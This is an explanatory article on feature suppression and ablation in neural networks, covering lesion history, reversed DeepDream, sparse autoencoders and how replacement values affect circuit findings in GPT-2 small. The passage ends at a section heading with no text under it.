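# Feature suppression and ablation as ways to study what neural networks represent

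## What does it mean to suppress a feature in a neural network?

Researchers suppress a feature in a trained neural network by weakening or removing the internal signal for something the network responds to, then measure how the output changes. If an image classifier can no longer tell a 4 from a 9 after a signal is removed, that signal was probably involved in telling them apart. Full removal is called ablation, a term AI researchers took from biology and surgery. The method is part of interpretability research, which tries to find out what networks learn. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, argues that this research is needed because engineers specify how a network learns but not what it learns.

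### An image classifier and a language model

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list from it. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits. Its input is the 784 pixel values of a 28 by 28 image. Next come a hidden layer of 20 units, a hidden layer of 10 units, and an output layer with one unit for each digit. Each hidden unit multiplies the numbers from the layer below by its own weights and adds up the products. It outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative, and this output is the unit's activation for that image. Training adjusts the weights. After training on 60,000 labelled images, the network classified 94.6% of 10,000 new images correctly. Larger image networks consist mostly of convolutional layers, where a unit (also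 called a channel) applies the same few weights at every place in the image, so its activation is a map of numbers rather than a single number.

Language models have a different layout. GPT-2 small, an old model with 124 million weights that researchers still use because it is easy to take apart, reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For every token it keeps a running vector of 768 numbers, the residual stream. The vector starts as a code for the token and its position and then passes through 12 layers. Leaving aside a rescaling step, each layer adds to it twice:

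h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attn stands for the layer's attention heads, of which GPT-2 small has 12 per layer. A head moves information between positions by computing a weight for each earlier token and adding a weighted mixture of what those positions hold. MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, is a block of units much like those of the digit classifier, and it works on each position separately. Because every part only adds to the stream, the final vector equals the starting vector plus everything the 12 layers added. A researcher can therefore remove one contribution and keep the others, although later layers will then compute from an altered stream. A last matrix turns the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable token.

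Much of the work on GPT-2 small uses one task, indirect object identification. Wang, Variengien and colleagues chose this task in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) because a simple rule solves it. The model receives an unfinished sentence, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", and the right next word is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Wang and colleagues generated these sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their main measure was the logit margin, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and a margin of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

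The right name ranked above the wrong one in 99.3% of sentences. This test is lenient because it compares only two words. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) counted a success only if the first word GPT-2 small produced was the right name, and they measured a success rate of 79.7% on 300 sentences of the same type.

### What counts as a feature

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and the simplest place to look for one is a single unit. A unit would be a good candidate if it is strongly active at the word "blue", stays near zero elsewhere, and pushes the output towards blue things when someone increases its activation. Many units, however, respond strongly to several things with no evident connection, which is called polysemanticity.

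For this reason, researchers now more often look for directions. A layer's activations form a vector h, and a direction d is a vector of length 1 in the same space. The feature's strength is the dot product h·d, which measures how far h extends along d. A single unit is the special case in which d has one entry equal to 1 and zeros everywhere else.

Under Barez and colleagues' definition, a feature's activation must predict a concept and also causally affect the concept's presence or expression. Researchers therefore can't establish that something is a feature until they have changed it and observed the output. Barez and colleagues also warn that one successful intervention may not reveal every way a model represents a concept. For example, a direction that switches a chat model's refusals on and off may be only one of several ways the model represents refusal.

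One way to find a direction is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a layer's activations. The probe's weights define the direction. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi trained a probe on the residual stream of GPT-2 small to predict whether the model would get a sentence wrong, and it scored 0.929 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A good score shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the network uses it.

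A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set, or dictionary. An encoder turns h into a long list of coefficients z, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation:

ĥ = b + Dz

Each column of D is one direction, and b is a constant. Training minimises the squared difference between h and ĥ plus a penalty that keeps z sparse. The autoencoder that Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi used has 24,576 directions, 32 for each of the 768 dimensions of the stream. People or other language models then label each direction by looking at the text that activates it.

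A sparse autoencoder's training objective does not guarantee that its dictionary entries match the variables the network computes with, as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. One concept may be spread over several entries, or a specialised entry may absorb part of a broader one. An inactive entry is therefore poor evidence that the concept is absent, and deleting an entry may not remove the concept.

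### Suppression, ablation and amplification

Suppression means any reduction of a feature's activation. For a feature along direction d, the researcher replaces h with

h − α(h·d)d

where α lies between 0 and 1. Small values weaken the feature. At α = 1 nothing of it remains along d, and this is ablation. Amplification increases the activation, usually by adding some multiple of d to h, and people who work on language models generally call it steering. For an entry in a sparse autoencoder the arithmetic is much the same: subtract the entry's coefficient times its column of D. Strictly, ablation requires only that the new value carry no information about the input. Zero is one such value and an average over many inputs is another, and the choice can change the result.

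A feature can also be suppressed without changing the network, by altering the input until the feature's activation is low. Image researchers have long done the opposite with activation maximisation, in which an optimiser constructs an image that activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) reviews this technique alongside ablation. The same optimiser can instead minimise the activation, producing an image that keeps the unit, or a whole layer, low.

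Changing the input lets every layer of the network run as usual, but it seldom changes only one feature. Replacing the second "John" in the example with "Peter" removes the signal that a name has occurred twice. It also removes everything else that depended on that word being "John", and the sentence no longer has a single right answer. Intervening inside the network leaves the input and all earlier computation unchanged, but later layers may then have to work from activations unlike any that arose in training.

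Removing a component also differs from removing a feature, because a unit or an attention head may carry many features. Meyes and colleagues deleted the units of their digit classifier one at a time by setting the incoming weights to zero. Without unit 19 of the first hidden layer, the network mainly had trouble with the digit 1, which might suggest that the unit represents that digit. Without unit 12, overall accuracy fell by 44.5 percentage points, and the network misread most 1s, 4s, 7s and 9s. They suspect that these digits share some visual property, since the misread images lie close together on a map of image similarity. But unit 12 could equally have carried several properties, and deleting it would then have removed them all.

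"Feature suppression" has other meanings elsewhere in machine learning. In contrastive training, where a network learns to tell examples apart, it refers to easy features such as colour crowding out others such as shape, as in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021). In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), it means the tendency of some sparse autoencoders to underestimate how strongly a feature is active.

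### From brain lesions to ablation studies

The reasoning is much older than computers. In the late eighteenth century, Franz Gall proposed that different mental traits are located in different regions of the brain, and that bumps on the skull reveal them. Pierre Flourens tested the idea by removing parts of animals' brains. The animals lost coordination and balance without a cerebellum, and motor function and judgement without a cerebrum. His instruments were too crude for precise lesions, and smaller cuts produced no specific deficits. He concluded that cognitive functions are spread over the whole cerebrum, according to *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?*

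Gall objected that no one could remove one part of the brain without affecting its neighbours. He also denied that the loss of a function after damage proves the damaged part solely responsible for it, according to *Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum*. His skull readings have not lasted, but both objections apply almost unchanged to artificial neural networks.

Better evidence for localisation came from patients. In 1861 the surgeon Paul Broca described a man who had lost fluent speech after a stroke but still understood what people said to him. A post-mortem showed damage in the man's frontal lobe. Broca then examined eight more patients who had been unable to speak and found a similar lesion in each. *Person, Population, Mechanism* treats this series as a model of how single cases can support a general conclusion. In the twentieth century Brenda Milner and colleagues studied the patient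 H.M., who could barely form new memories after surgeons removed most of his hippocampus.

Genon, Reid and colleagues (2018), in *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, regard the causal link as the great strength of evidence from brain lesions. They also list three things that weaken this evidence: patients may have had other impairments before the lesion, brains reorganise after damage, and different neural systems can produce the same behaviour, in which case no one region need be both necessary and sufficient for that behaviour.

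Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, brought the word "ablation" into computing in a 1975 tutorial on speech-understanding systems. These systems combined many modules, and even their builders could not say how much each one contributed. Newell proposed removing modules and observing the change in performance. This method works only if the program still runs with a part missing, and many early AI programs could not run that way.

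The term has since loosened. Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025) write in *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* that most machine-learning papers use an "ablation study" to justify a design, by training a version without some new component to show that the component helps. Hütten and colleagues instead damaged finished networks, including DETR, which finds objects in images and draws boxes around them. When DETR's designers trained it without any of the blocks in its encoder (the half that processes the image), accuracy fell by 3.9 percentage points. When Hütten and colleagues set half of the encoder's attention weights to zero in the finished network, the accuracy of the boxes fell by 39 points. These are different measures of accuracy, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But one has to damage a trained network to learn what it relies on, because a network trained without a part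 can learn to manage without it.

### What a failure after removal implies

If a behaviour fails without X, then X was needed for it under the tested conditions, which include the set of inputs, the value that replaced X, and the state of the rest of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats lesion studies and network ablations as the same kind of experiment, with three variables: the input, the output, and a yes-or-no variable for the part under study. Amplification supports a different claim. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), ablation suggests that a feature is necessary on a distribution of inputs, while steering suggests that it is sufficient in a context.

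Knowing that a part is needed for a behavior can mislead us about what the part does. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the lesion method on a chip that engineers understand completely, the processor of an early Atari games console. In a simulation, they disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the remaining transistors stopped only one game when disabled. These transistors help to implement simple operations such as addition, so it would be wrong to conclude, as lesion studies usually do, that they are specific to that game.

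If a behaviour survives the suppression of X, the result is harder to interpret. The network may never have used X, or it may have used X but can produce the behaviour without it, since other components sometimes compensate for a missing one. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore hold that necessity must always be interpreted relative to the interventions and contexts tested.

Within these limits, ablation is a good way to catch explanations that rest on correlation alone. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi searched for autoencoder features that were more active when GPT-2 small failed at indirect object identification. The feature with the strongest link to failure, labeled as being about cryptographic keys, was on average 56 times as active on failed sentences as on successful ones. It was nearly inactive except in the 45 sentences where the object changing hands was "the keys". GPT-2 small failed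 on 93.3% of those sentences and 7.5% of the rest. When they subtracted the feature from the residual stream at every position, accuracy on the 45 sentences went from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three right answers to two. Removing this one feature at this one layer did not repair the failure, which counts against the explanation that the model takes door keys for encryption keys and that this mistake interferes with the names. But nine other features had nearly as strong a link to the failure, and the experiment left all of them in place.

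## What happens to an image when it is altered to quiet a layer?

DeepDream alters a picture to exaggerate whatever a layer of an image network responds to. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) introduced it with pictures in which towers rose from the horizon and birds appeared among leaves. One network had trained mostly on images of animals, and if a cloud looked slightly like a bird, the procedure made it look more like one. This strengthened the bird-related activations, so each pass made the cloud more birdlike until a detailed bird appeared. Lower layers produced strokes and simple ornaments, while higher layers produced whole objects. Changing one sign in the procedure makes it suppress the layer's response instead.

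### The procedure and its reversal

The procedure first runs the picture through the network and records the activation aᵢ of every unit in the chosen layer. It then computes one score for the whole layer:

L = ½ Σ aᵢ²

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, give the squared activations as DeepDream's objective, and the factor of ½ only tidies the algebra. Next comes the gradient of L with respect to the pixels. This is a list with one number per pixel value, stating how fast L would rise if that value rose. The network's weights stay fixed. Adding a small multiple η of the gradient to the picture x raises L, and subtracting it lowers L:

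x ← x + η∇L (amplification)

x ← x − η∇L (suppression)

The altered picture then goes back through the network, and the steps repeat. The gradient of ½a² is a times the gradient of a, so a unit's influence on the picture is proportional to its current activation. Strongly active units dominate and inactive units have no influence, which is why DeepDream exaggerates features the layer already detects.

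Suppose the layer has a single unit, a = ReLU(w·x), where ReLU replaces negative totals with zero and w is a vector of weights with unit length. While the unit is active, the gradient of a²/2 with respect to x is aw, so a step of size 0.5 changes the activation by half its current value. The table starts from an activation of 4. Its last column shows the result of minimising the total before ReLU instead.

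| Step | Ascent on a²/2 | Descent on a²/2 | Descent on w·x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 231 | 0.004 | −1 |
| 20 | 13,301 | 0.000004 | −6 |

Amplification can continue without limit here, whereas suppression changes the image less and less as the activation approaches zero. Gradient descent on a²/2 moves the image toward x − (w·x)w, which is the formula for ablating a direction, applied to pixels instead of internal activations. Even complete suppression would therefore only remove one pattern from the original image.

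A layer with several units can become quieter overall while some of its units become more active. For example, a picture might have two pixels, with values 4 and 2.5, and the layer might have two units, with weights (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8). The first unit's activation is 4, and the second unit is silent because its total is −0.4. One descent step lowers the first pixel to 2, which halves the first unit's activation but switches the second unit on by raising its total to 0.8. L still falls from 8 to 2.32.

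Working code differs from this example in ways that would affect a reversal. TensorFlow's programming tutorial *DeepDream* maximises the average activation instead of the sum of squares, so strongly active units no longer get extra weight. The code also clips pixel values to a fixed range, which limits amplification, and divides the gradient by its own standard deviation. In a reversed run, this division would keep the steps about the same size until the layer was almost silent, so most of the fade-out in the table would disappear.

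### Pushing a unit below zero

ReLU stops the unit's output from falling below zero, but a researcher can avoid this limit by minimising w·x, the total before ReLU. The gradient of w·x is w however low the total is, so every step in the example subtracts another 0.5. The total reaches zero after eight steps and keeps falling. The picture loses what excites the unit until the total reaches zero, and then gains patterns that inhibit the unit through negative weights.

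*Learned Features*, a textbook chapter on visualising networks, describes unit 484 in layer "mixed4d" of Inception V1, an image classifier built at Google. Wheels activate this unit most strongly. Altering an image to minimise the unit's value before ReLU produces something that seems to have eyes. The chapter concludes that a unit's positive and negative activations are unrelated.

Pictures like this are hard to read, partly because all optimised pictures are. Olah and colleagues found that optimisation without constraints mostly produces high-frequency noise that the network responds to strongly but that does not occur in real photographs. Researchers therefore blur the picture as it develops, penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or shift and rotate the picture slightly between steps. These constraints make the result readable, but the stronger ones make it harder to tell what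 came from the network and what came from the constraint.

Another difficulty is that ReLU turns totals of −1 and −50 into zero, so later layers receive the same value. An optimiser that drives the total down to −50 therefore amplifies a difference that has no effect on the rest of the network. Automatic labels are little help either. Network Dissection, which matches units to human concepts, uses only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations, so it does not label what inhibits the unit.

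People can still get some use out of images that barely activate a unit. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed ten participants some images that activated a channel of Inception V1 very strongly and others that activated it very weakly. The participants then chose which of two new photographs activated the channel strongly. They were right 92% of the time when the examples were real photographs and 82% when an optimiser had made them, compared with 50% for guessing.

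In a second experiment, with 23 people, Borowski and colleagues varied what the participants saw. Adding weakly activating examples tended to improve accuracy, though not every difference was statistically significant. But the task favoured such examples, because the wrong answer was also a photograph from the bottom of the channel's activation range. A participant could reject it for resembling the weak examples without knowing what activates the channel.

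### What inhibition is for

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2024), in *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds*, argue that inhibition differs from excitation in more than its sign. About half of the learned weights in a typical network are negative, but complex features are usually described only by the parts that excite them. A rabbit detector, for example, is described as a combination of legs, ears and eyes. Because ReLU sets negative totals to zero, inhibition can change a unit's output only when there is some excitation to cancel. Hamblin and colleagues propose that each feature has an "inhibitory feature surround", which makes the unit's excitatory response more selective.

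Suppose that circular edges add 6 to the wheel unit's total, and that eyes contain circular edges too. Without inhibition, the unit's activation would be 6 for both wheels and eyes. If an eye detector in the layer below subtracts 7 whenever an eye is present, the activation stays at 6 for a wheel but falls to 0 for an eye. On this reading, eyes inhibit the unit because they resemble wheels and the network would otherwise confuse the two. The numbers are invented and unit 484 may work differently, but the example shows how a picture of pure inhibition can mislead by leaving out this resemblance.

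Hamblin and colleagues also introduced a technique for visualising the surround. It produces "maximally tense images", which excite and inhibit a feature at the same time, so they show inhibition where there is excitation to cancel. If their theory is right, a unit that loses its inhibitory connections should respond to a wider range of images. They cut such connections inside networks and report that the results support the theory.

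Neuroscientists have applied a method closely related to activation minimisation to models of real neurons. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) recorded from the visual cortex of macaques viewing thousands of photographs. They trained networks to predict each neuron's firing, then optimised noise images to raise or lower the prediction. They also ranked 1.2 million photographs by predicted response.

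The outcome depended on how active a neuron was at rest. Many neurons fire steadily even when the screen is plain grey, and the images that excited them least had a consistent structure, such as a particular contour, texture or combination of colours. Karantzas and colleagues tested 315 neurons in the primary visual cortex with graded responses of this kind. For 281 of them, the photographs with the lowest predicted responses resembled one another significantly more than they resembled random photographs.

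Neurons that are nearly silent at rest were more like a ReLU unit already at zero, since their firing could barely decrease. When the model picked the photograph it predicted would excite such a neuron least, the neuron's recorded response could be almost anywhere in its range. Most of the findings concern predicted rather than recorded firing, and the check against recordings used only 75 photographs for the primary visual cortex and 150 for a later area, V4.

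In one control simulation, Karantzas and colleagues modelled an idealised complex cell, a type of neuron. They computed its response by squaring the outputs of several filters and pooling them. The photographs that activated the simulated cell least showed no coherent pattern. This result is directly relevant to DeepDream, whose score for a layer has much the same form as the cell's response.

### Does the content leave the layer?

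A changed output is poor evidence that a layer has lost the content of a picture. An adversarial image is a picture with changes too slight for people to notice that cause a network to misclassify it. In *FDA*, Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019) examined what remains of the original picture in a network's deep layers when it processes an adversarial image. They used feature inversion, in which an optimiser builds a new picture whose activations at one layer match a stored set.

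Ganeshan and colleagues rebuilt pictures from the activations of an adversarial image and of the original, and the two looked remarkably alike. They explain that ordinary attacks optimise only the final scores, so an attack can succeed without removing the evidence in earlier layers. The attacks do alter that evidence, though. In ResNet-152, another image classifier, the distance between the two sets of activations just before the final scores averaged between 0.37 and 0.60 depending on the attack, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means perpendicular.

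A layer may also fall quiet while the picture looks unchanged. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, warn that maximising an activation starting from a real photograph can easily produce an adversarial image, such as a school bus that looks almost the same as before but that the network labels an ostrich. Minimisation follows the same kind of gradient, so a reversed DeepDream might silence a layer by adding faint noise, with the dog in the photograph still plainly visible.

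### An experiment still to be done

Literature searches found no systematic study of DeepDream run in reverse. The findings above still support some predictions, which researchers already have the tools to test.

Nguyen and colleagues note that activation maximisation often converges on similar pictures from different random starting points. The first prediction is that descent on squared activations will not, because it removes whatever each photograph contains and then fades out. Minimising the totals before ReLU should bring back some convergence, towards whatever inhibits the layer. A researcher could run all three procedures on the same few hundred photographs and score the results with a model of perceptual similarity, as Karantzas and colleagues did for their neurons.

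Some units may also fall silent only when something new is added to the image. Most units add a constant, called a bias, to their weighted sum, so that a = ReLU(w·x + b). If b is zero, removing what excites the unit is enough to silence it. If b is positive, the unit is active even when every pixel value is zero, so a reversed run has to add something that inhibits it. Neurons differ in a similar way, since some fire steadily at rest and others are nearly silent. To test this, one could sort a layer's units by their activation on a blank grey image, then reverse DeepDream on each group separately. New structure should appear mainly in the images for the group that was active on grey.

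The effect should also depend on the layer's depth. Quieting a low layer should weaken edges and fine texture, leaving a flatter, blurrier photograph. The outcome for a high layer is harder to predict, because the objects might dissolve or the optimiser might find noise that hides them from this one network. Adding random noise of the same overall size as the alteration would give a baseline for how much any disturbance lowers the layer's activations.

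Karantzas and colleagues checked their least exciting images on separately trained models. The same check would help here but wouldn't be decisive, because adversarial noise made for one network often works on others. People should therefore also try to name what is in the altered photograph. If they can still name the dog and the second network still classifies it correctly, the reversed run has exploited a weakness of the first network without removing the dog from the picture.

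## What should replace an activation that has been removed?

Each layer of a network needs a value for every input, so a removed activation must be replaced with another value. Even deleting a unit does this. When Meyes and colleagues deleted units from their digit classifier, the layers above received zeros from those units. An ablation can therefore damage performance either by removing the original value or by inserting the new one. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) states that papers often leave the replacement value implicit and argues for comparing an ablation with others of the same size.

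### Seven ways to fill the gap

Let A(x) be the activation of a component A, such as a unit or an attention head, on input x. M(x) is the network's normal output, and M(x, a) is its output when a researcher sets A to the value a and lets everything after it run as usual. The common methods differ only in which value they choose for a.

| Method | Value inserted on input x | Removes all information about x? |
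|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Yes |
| Mean | E[A(X′)] | Yes |
| Resample | A(X′) | Yes |
| Optimal | a*, the constant with the lowest expected loss | Yes |
| Counterfactual mean | E[A(π(X′))] | Yes |
| Counterfactual | A(π(x)) | No |
| Gaussian noise | A(x) + ε | No |

X′ is another input, drawn at random from the same task independently of x. E is the average over such draws, and ε is normally distributed noise. π is a rule that turns each input into a similar one without the information of interest. For example, it might turn "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" into "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to", where no name occurs twice.

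The last column uses the definition in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024), where an ablation is total if the inserted value is statistically independent of the input and partial otherwise. Adding Gaussian noise is partial because the noisy activation still contains A(x). Counterfactual ablation is partial because Anna's sentence still includes the store and the drink. The meaning of "resample ablation" varies between papers. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) and several later papers use it for activations taken from altered sentences like Anna's.

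Even a total ablation can leave part of an activation in place. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average over many inputs and its deviation from that average on the current input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. If a head pushes the output towards names by the same amount in every sentence of the indirect object task, mean ablation keeps that push and zero ablation removes it. Both ablations still count as total because a constant push carries no information about which sentence the model was given.

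How the mean is computed also matters. Li and Janson computed a separate mean for each position in the sentence, using 20,000 sentences. Few sentences are long enough to reach the last positions, so a mean there could nearly reproduce one sentence's own activation and reveal which sentence it was. Li and Janson pooled the late positions to avoid this.

Researchers can also zero the wrong activations. An attention layer passes the outputs of its heads through a final matrix that mixes them, so zeroing some channels after this matrix removes part of every head's output. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares this mistake with the correct procedure on a copying task. The two procedures' estimates of each head's effect had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

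### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. In deletion, the network loses information about the input that later layers would have used. In spoofing, the inserted value supplies false information. The network may then respond as if it had received a different input, or the false information may conflict with information from other components, which can produce later activations that never arose in training.

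Li and Janson illustrate the difference with a network that relies entirely on A to tell two inputs apart. Normally it gives the right label a probability of 1. If it only lost the information, it should give each label a probability of 0.5. They measure loss as KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so the loss in this case would be log 2, or about 0.69. If a researcher inserts the activation from the other input, the network gives the wrong label a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite. Spoofing accounts for the whole difference, because the original activation is absent in both cases. The network produces the inserted value naturally, so using realistic values does not prevent spoofing.

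The same problem arises when researchers remove part of an input. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) tests whether networks that estimate how well a heart pumps use the part of the ultrasound scan that shows the ventricle. Setting those pixels to zero would leave a black patch, and the network might respond to the patch. The study instead fills the region with pixels sampled from elsewhere in the scan, which keeps the typical brightness but destroys the anatomy.

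Training could in principle make zero a safe replacement. Dropout, a training method that switches off random units at each step, teaches a network to treat a zero as a missing value. Li and Janson object that retraining changes the network the researcher wanted to understand, and that dropout encourages the network to spread the same computation over many components, which makes that computation harder to locate.

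### The best constant

Li and Janson start from a question: how well could the network have performed on the task without component A? If two ablations both remove all information about the input and one does more damage, the missing information cannot explain the extra damage. They therefore look for the constant that does the least:

g(a) = E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

a* = the value of a that minimises g(a)

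The loss L compares the altered output with the network's own original output rather than with the correct answer. Optimal ablation replaces the activation with a* on every input.

No total ablation has a lower expected loss than inserting a*. Let R be the value that a total ablation inserts, which may be random. R is independent of the input, so the expected loss when R = a is g(a), and the overall expected loss is E[g(R)]. This is an average of values of g, so it cannot be lower than the minimum of g, which is g(a*). The proof does not apply to counterfactual ablation or Gaussian noise, because the values they insert depend on the input. They can have a lower loss than a* because they leave some information in place.

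For example, suppose A is 0 or 2 with equal chance, the network outputs A², and the loss is the squared error against the original output, which is 0 or 4.

| Method | Value inserted | New output | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | (0 + 16)/2 = 8 |
| Mean | 1 | 1 | (1 + 9)/2 = 5 |
| Resample | 0 or 2 | 0 or 4 | (0 + 16)/2 = 8 |
| Optimal | √2 | 2 | (4 + 4)/2 = 4 |

Without information about A, the best guess at the output is 2, halfway between 0 and 4, and inserting √2 produces it. Deletion makes a loss of 4 unavoidable. Zero and resample ablation add another 4 through spoofing, and mean ablation adds 1. The mean is not the best constant here because the square of an average differs from the average of the squares. If the network output 3A instead, the mean would be the best constant, and Li and Janson show that this holds in general when the loss is squared error and the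 later computation is linear.

Gaussian noise has no fixed place in this ranking because its expected loss depends on its standard deviation. In the example, the expected loss is about 2.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5 and 11 with a standard deviation of 1. The strength of an intervention also matters for other replacements, so *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) repeats the same ablation at several strengths.

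There is no formula for a* in a real network, so Li and Janson started from the mean and improved it by gradient descent. They tested all 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resample ablation. They argue that the rest of the loss under those three methods was spoofing, which would make up about nine-tenths of the typical zero-ablation loss.

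Optimal ablation also had a lower loss than counterfactual ablation (88.9% of the counterfactual loss for the median component), even though it removes more information. Li and Janson take this as further evidence of spoofing. The choice of method also changed which components looked important. Optimal ablation's ranking of components had a correlation of 0.907 with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

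Replacing noise with a constant also helped researchers locate where GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, retrieves facts. In causal tracing, researchers corrupt the subject of a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", then restore the original activations of a few layers and measure how much of the lost probability of "Paris" returns. Gaussian noise on the subject lowered the average probability of the right answer from 30.6% to 12.3%, and an optimised constant lowered it to 8.7%. With the constant, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last word recovered 42.6% of the loss. With noise, no group of five attention layers there recovered more than 20.2%. Groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise, so the constant distinguished important layers more clearly.

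### Whether the replacement defines the task

Much of the dispute concerns circuits, which are subsets of a network's components that researchers propose as the mechanism for one behaviour. Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour remains, which is called the circuit's faithfulness. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for indirect object identification. When they replaced the other heads' activations with means from sentences containing three different names, the circuit kept 87% of the logit margin.

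Miller and colleagues repeated this test with small variations. The score fell when they took activations from single altered sentences instead of means. It also fell when they ablated at every position instead of only those the circuit leaves out. Cutting individual connections between components instead of replacing whole components raised the score, and its median reached well over 100% in the version that best matched the original hypothesis. Some settings gave scores below zero, which means that the circuit ranked the wrong name above the right one. Averaging the percentages of individual sentences also gave a much higher score than computing one percentage from the average margins.

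They conclude that no circuit can be called the best for a set of sentences until the ablation is specified, because the ablation partly determines the task. Their clearest case is a tiny transformer whose weights come from a compiler instead of training, so its algorithm is known exactly. At each position it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection, from the input to an attention head, carries only the position of each character. Positions are the same in every input, so replacing the activation with one from another input changes nothing, and the connection seems unnecessary. Zero ablation removes the position information, so the connection becomes essential.

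Earlier researchers tested three automatic circuit-finding methods that relied on resampling, but used the circuit found by zero ablation as the ground truth. None of the methods fully recovered it. When Miller and colleagues used the circuit found by resampling instead, all three methods recovered it perfectly. They apply the same reasoning to GPT-2 small, where they argue that researchers should use zero ablation if they want the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation if they only want to study how the model selects which name.

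Li and Janson's proof is consistent with this. It shows which replacement to use when studying the information a component carries about the input, but not whether a constant contribution, such as a steady push towards names, belongs in an explanation of the behaviour. Someone who thinks it does has a reason to use zeros despite the spoofing.

More recent scores still vary with the replacement method. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested several circuits under three replacements. They used indirect object identification and a task in which a four-layer transformer fills in argument names in Python documentation. ACDC and Edge Pruning search for circuits automatically, and "resample" means activations from altered inputs. A score of 1 means the circuit has the same average margin as the full model.

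| Circuit | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, found by hand | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| Indirect object, ACDC | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| Indirect object, Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |
| Python documentation, found by hand | 1.017 | 0.765 | 0.998 |

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the circuits make the same mistakes as the full model. On sentences where GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name, the hand-found circuit also preferred it in 10.0% of cases under optimal ablation, 15.2% under mean ablation and 40.6% under resample ablation. Resampling matched more of the model's errors partly because the circuit failed more often under it, including on about 9% of the sentences the model gets right. Still, optimal ablation was not a good guide to the model's errors, despite its low loss. Errors make up less than 1% of the sentences, so they hardly affect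 the average loss that the constants minimise.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) chose counterfactual replacement for *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of finding circuits. The advantage of taking the replacement activation from an altered input is that each component only takes values it would have on some real input. They acknowledge that the altered input largely defines the task. For example, if it replaces one name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name.

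Mueller and colleagues' results show how a benchmark can favour the kind of replacement used in its scoring. They ran one search method with three kinds of replacement and measured how far the resulting GPT-2 small circuits were from the full model on indirect object identification, where 0 is best. Counterfactual values gave 0.03, means 0.29 and optimised constants 0.30. They expected counterfactual values to do best because the scoring also used them. The advantage disappeared on a model that they had trained to contain a known circuit, where the search scored 0.73 with counterfactual values, 0.78 with means and 0.77 with optimised constants (higher is better). *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) similarly reports that gradient-based methods that do well under counterfactual replacement do much worse under zero ablation.

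Optimal ablation can also require too much computation. Li and Janson search for the circuit and the replacement constants together, because the best constants depend on which other components are missing. Mueller and colleagues did not have enough compute for this joint search and fitted the constants separately, so their comparison does not fully test the method.

### Values the network never produces

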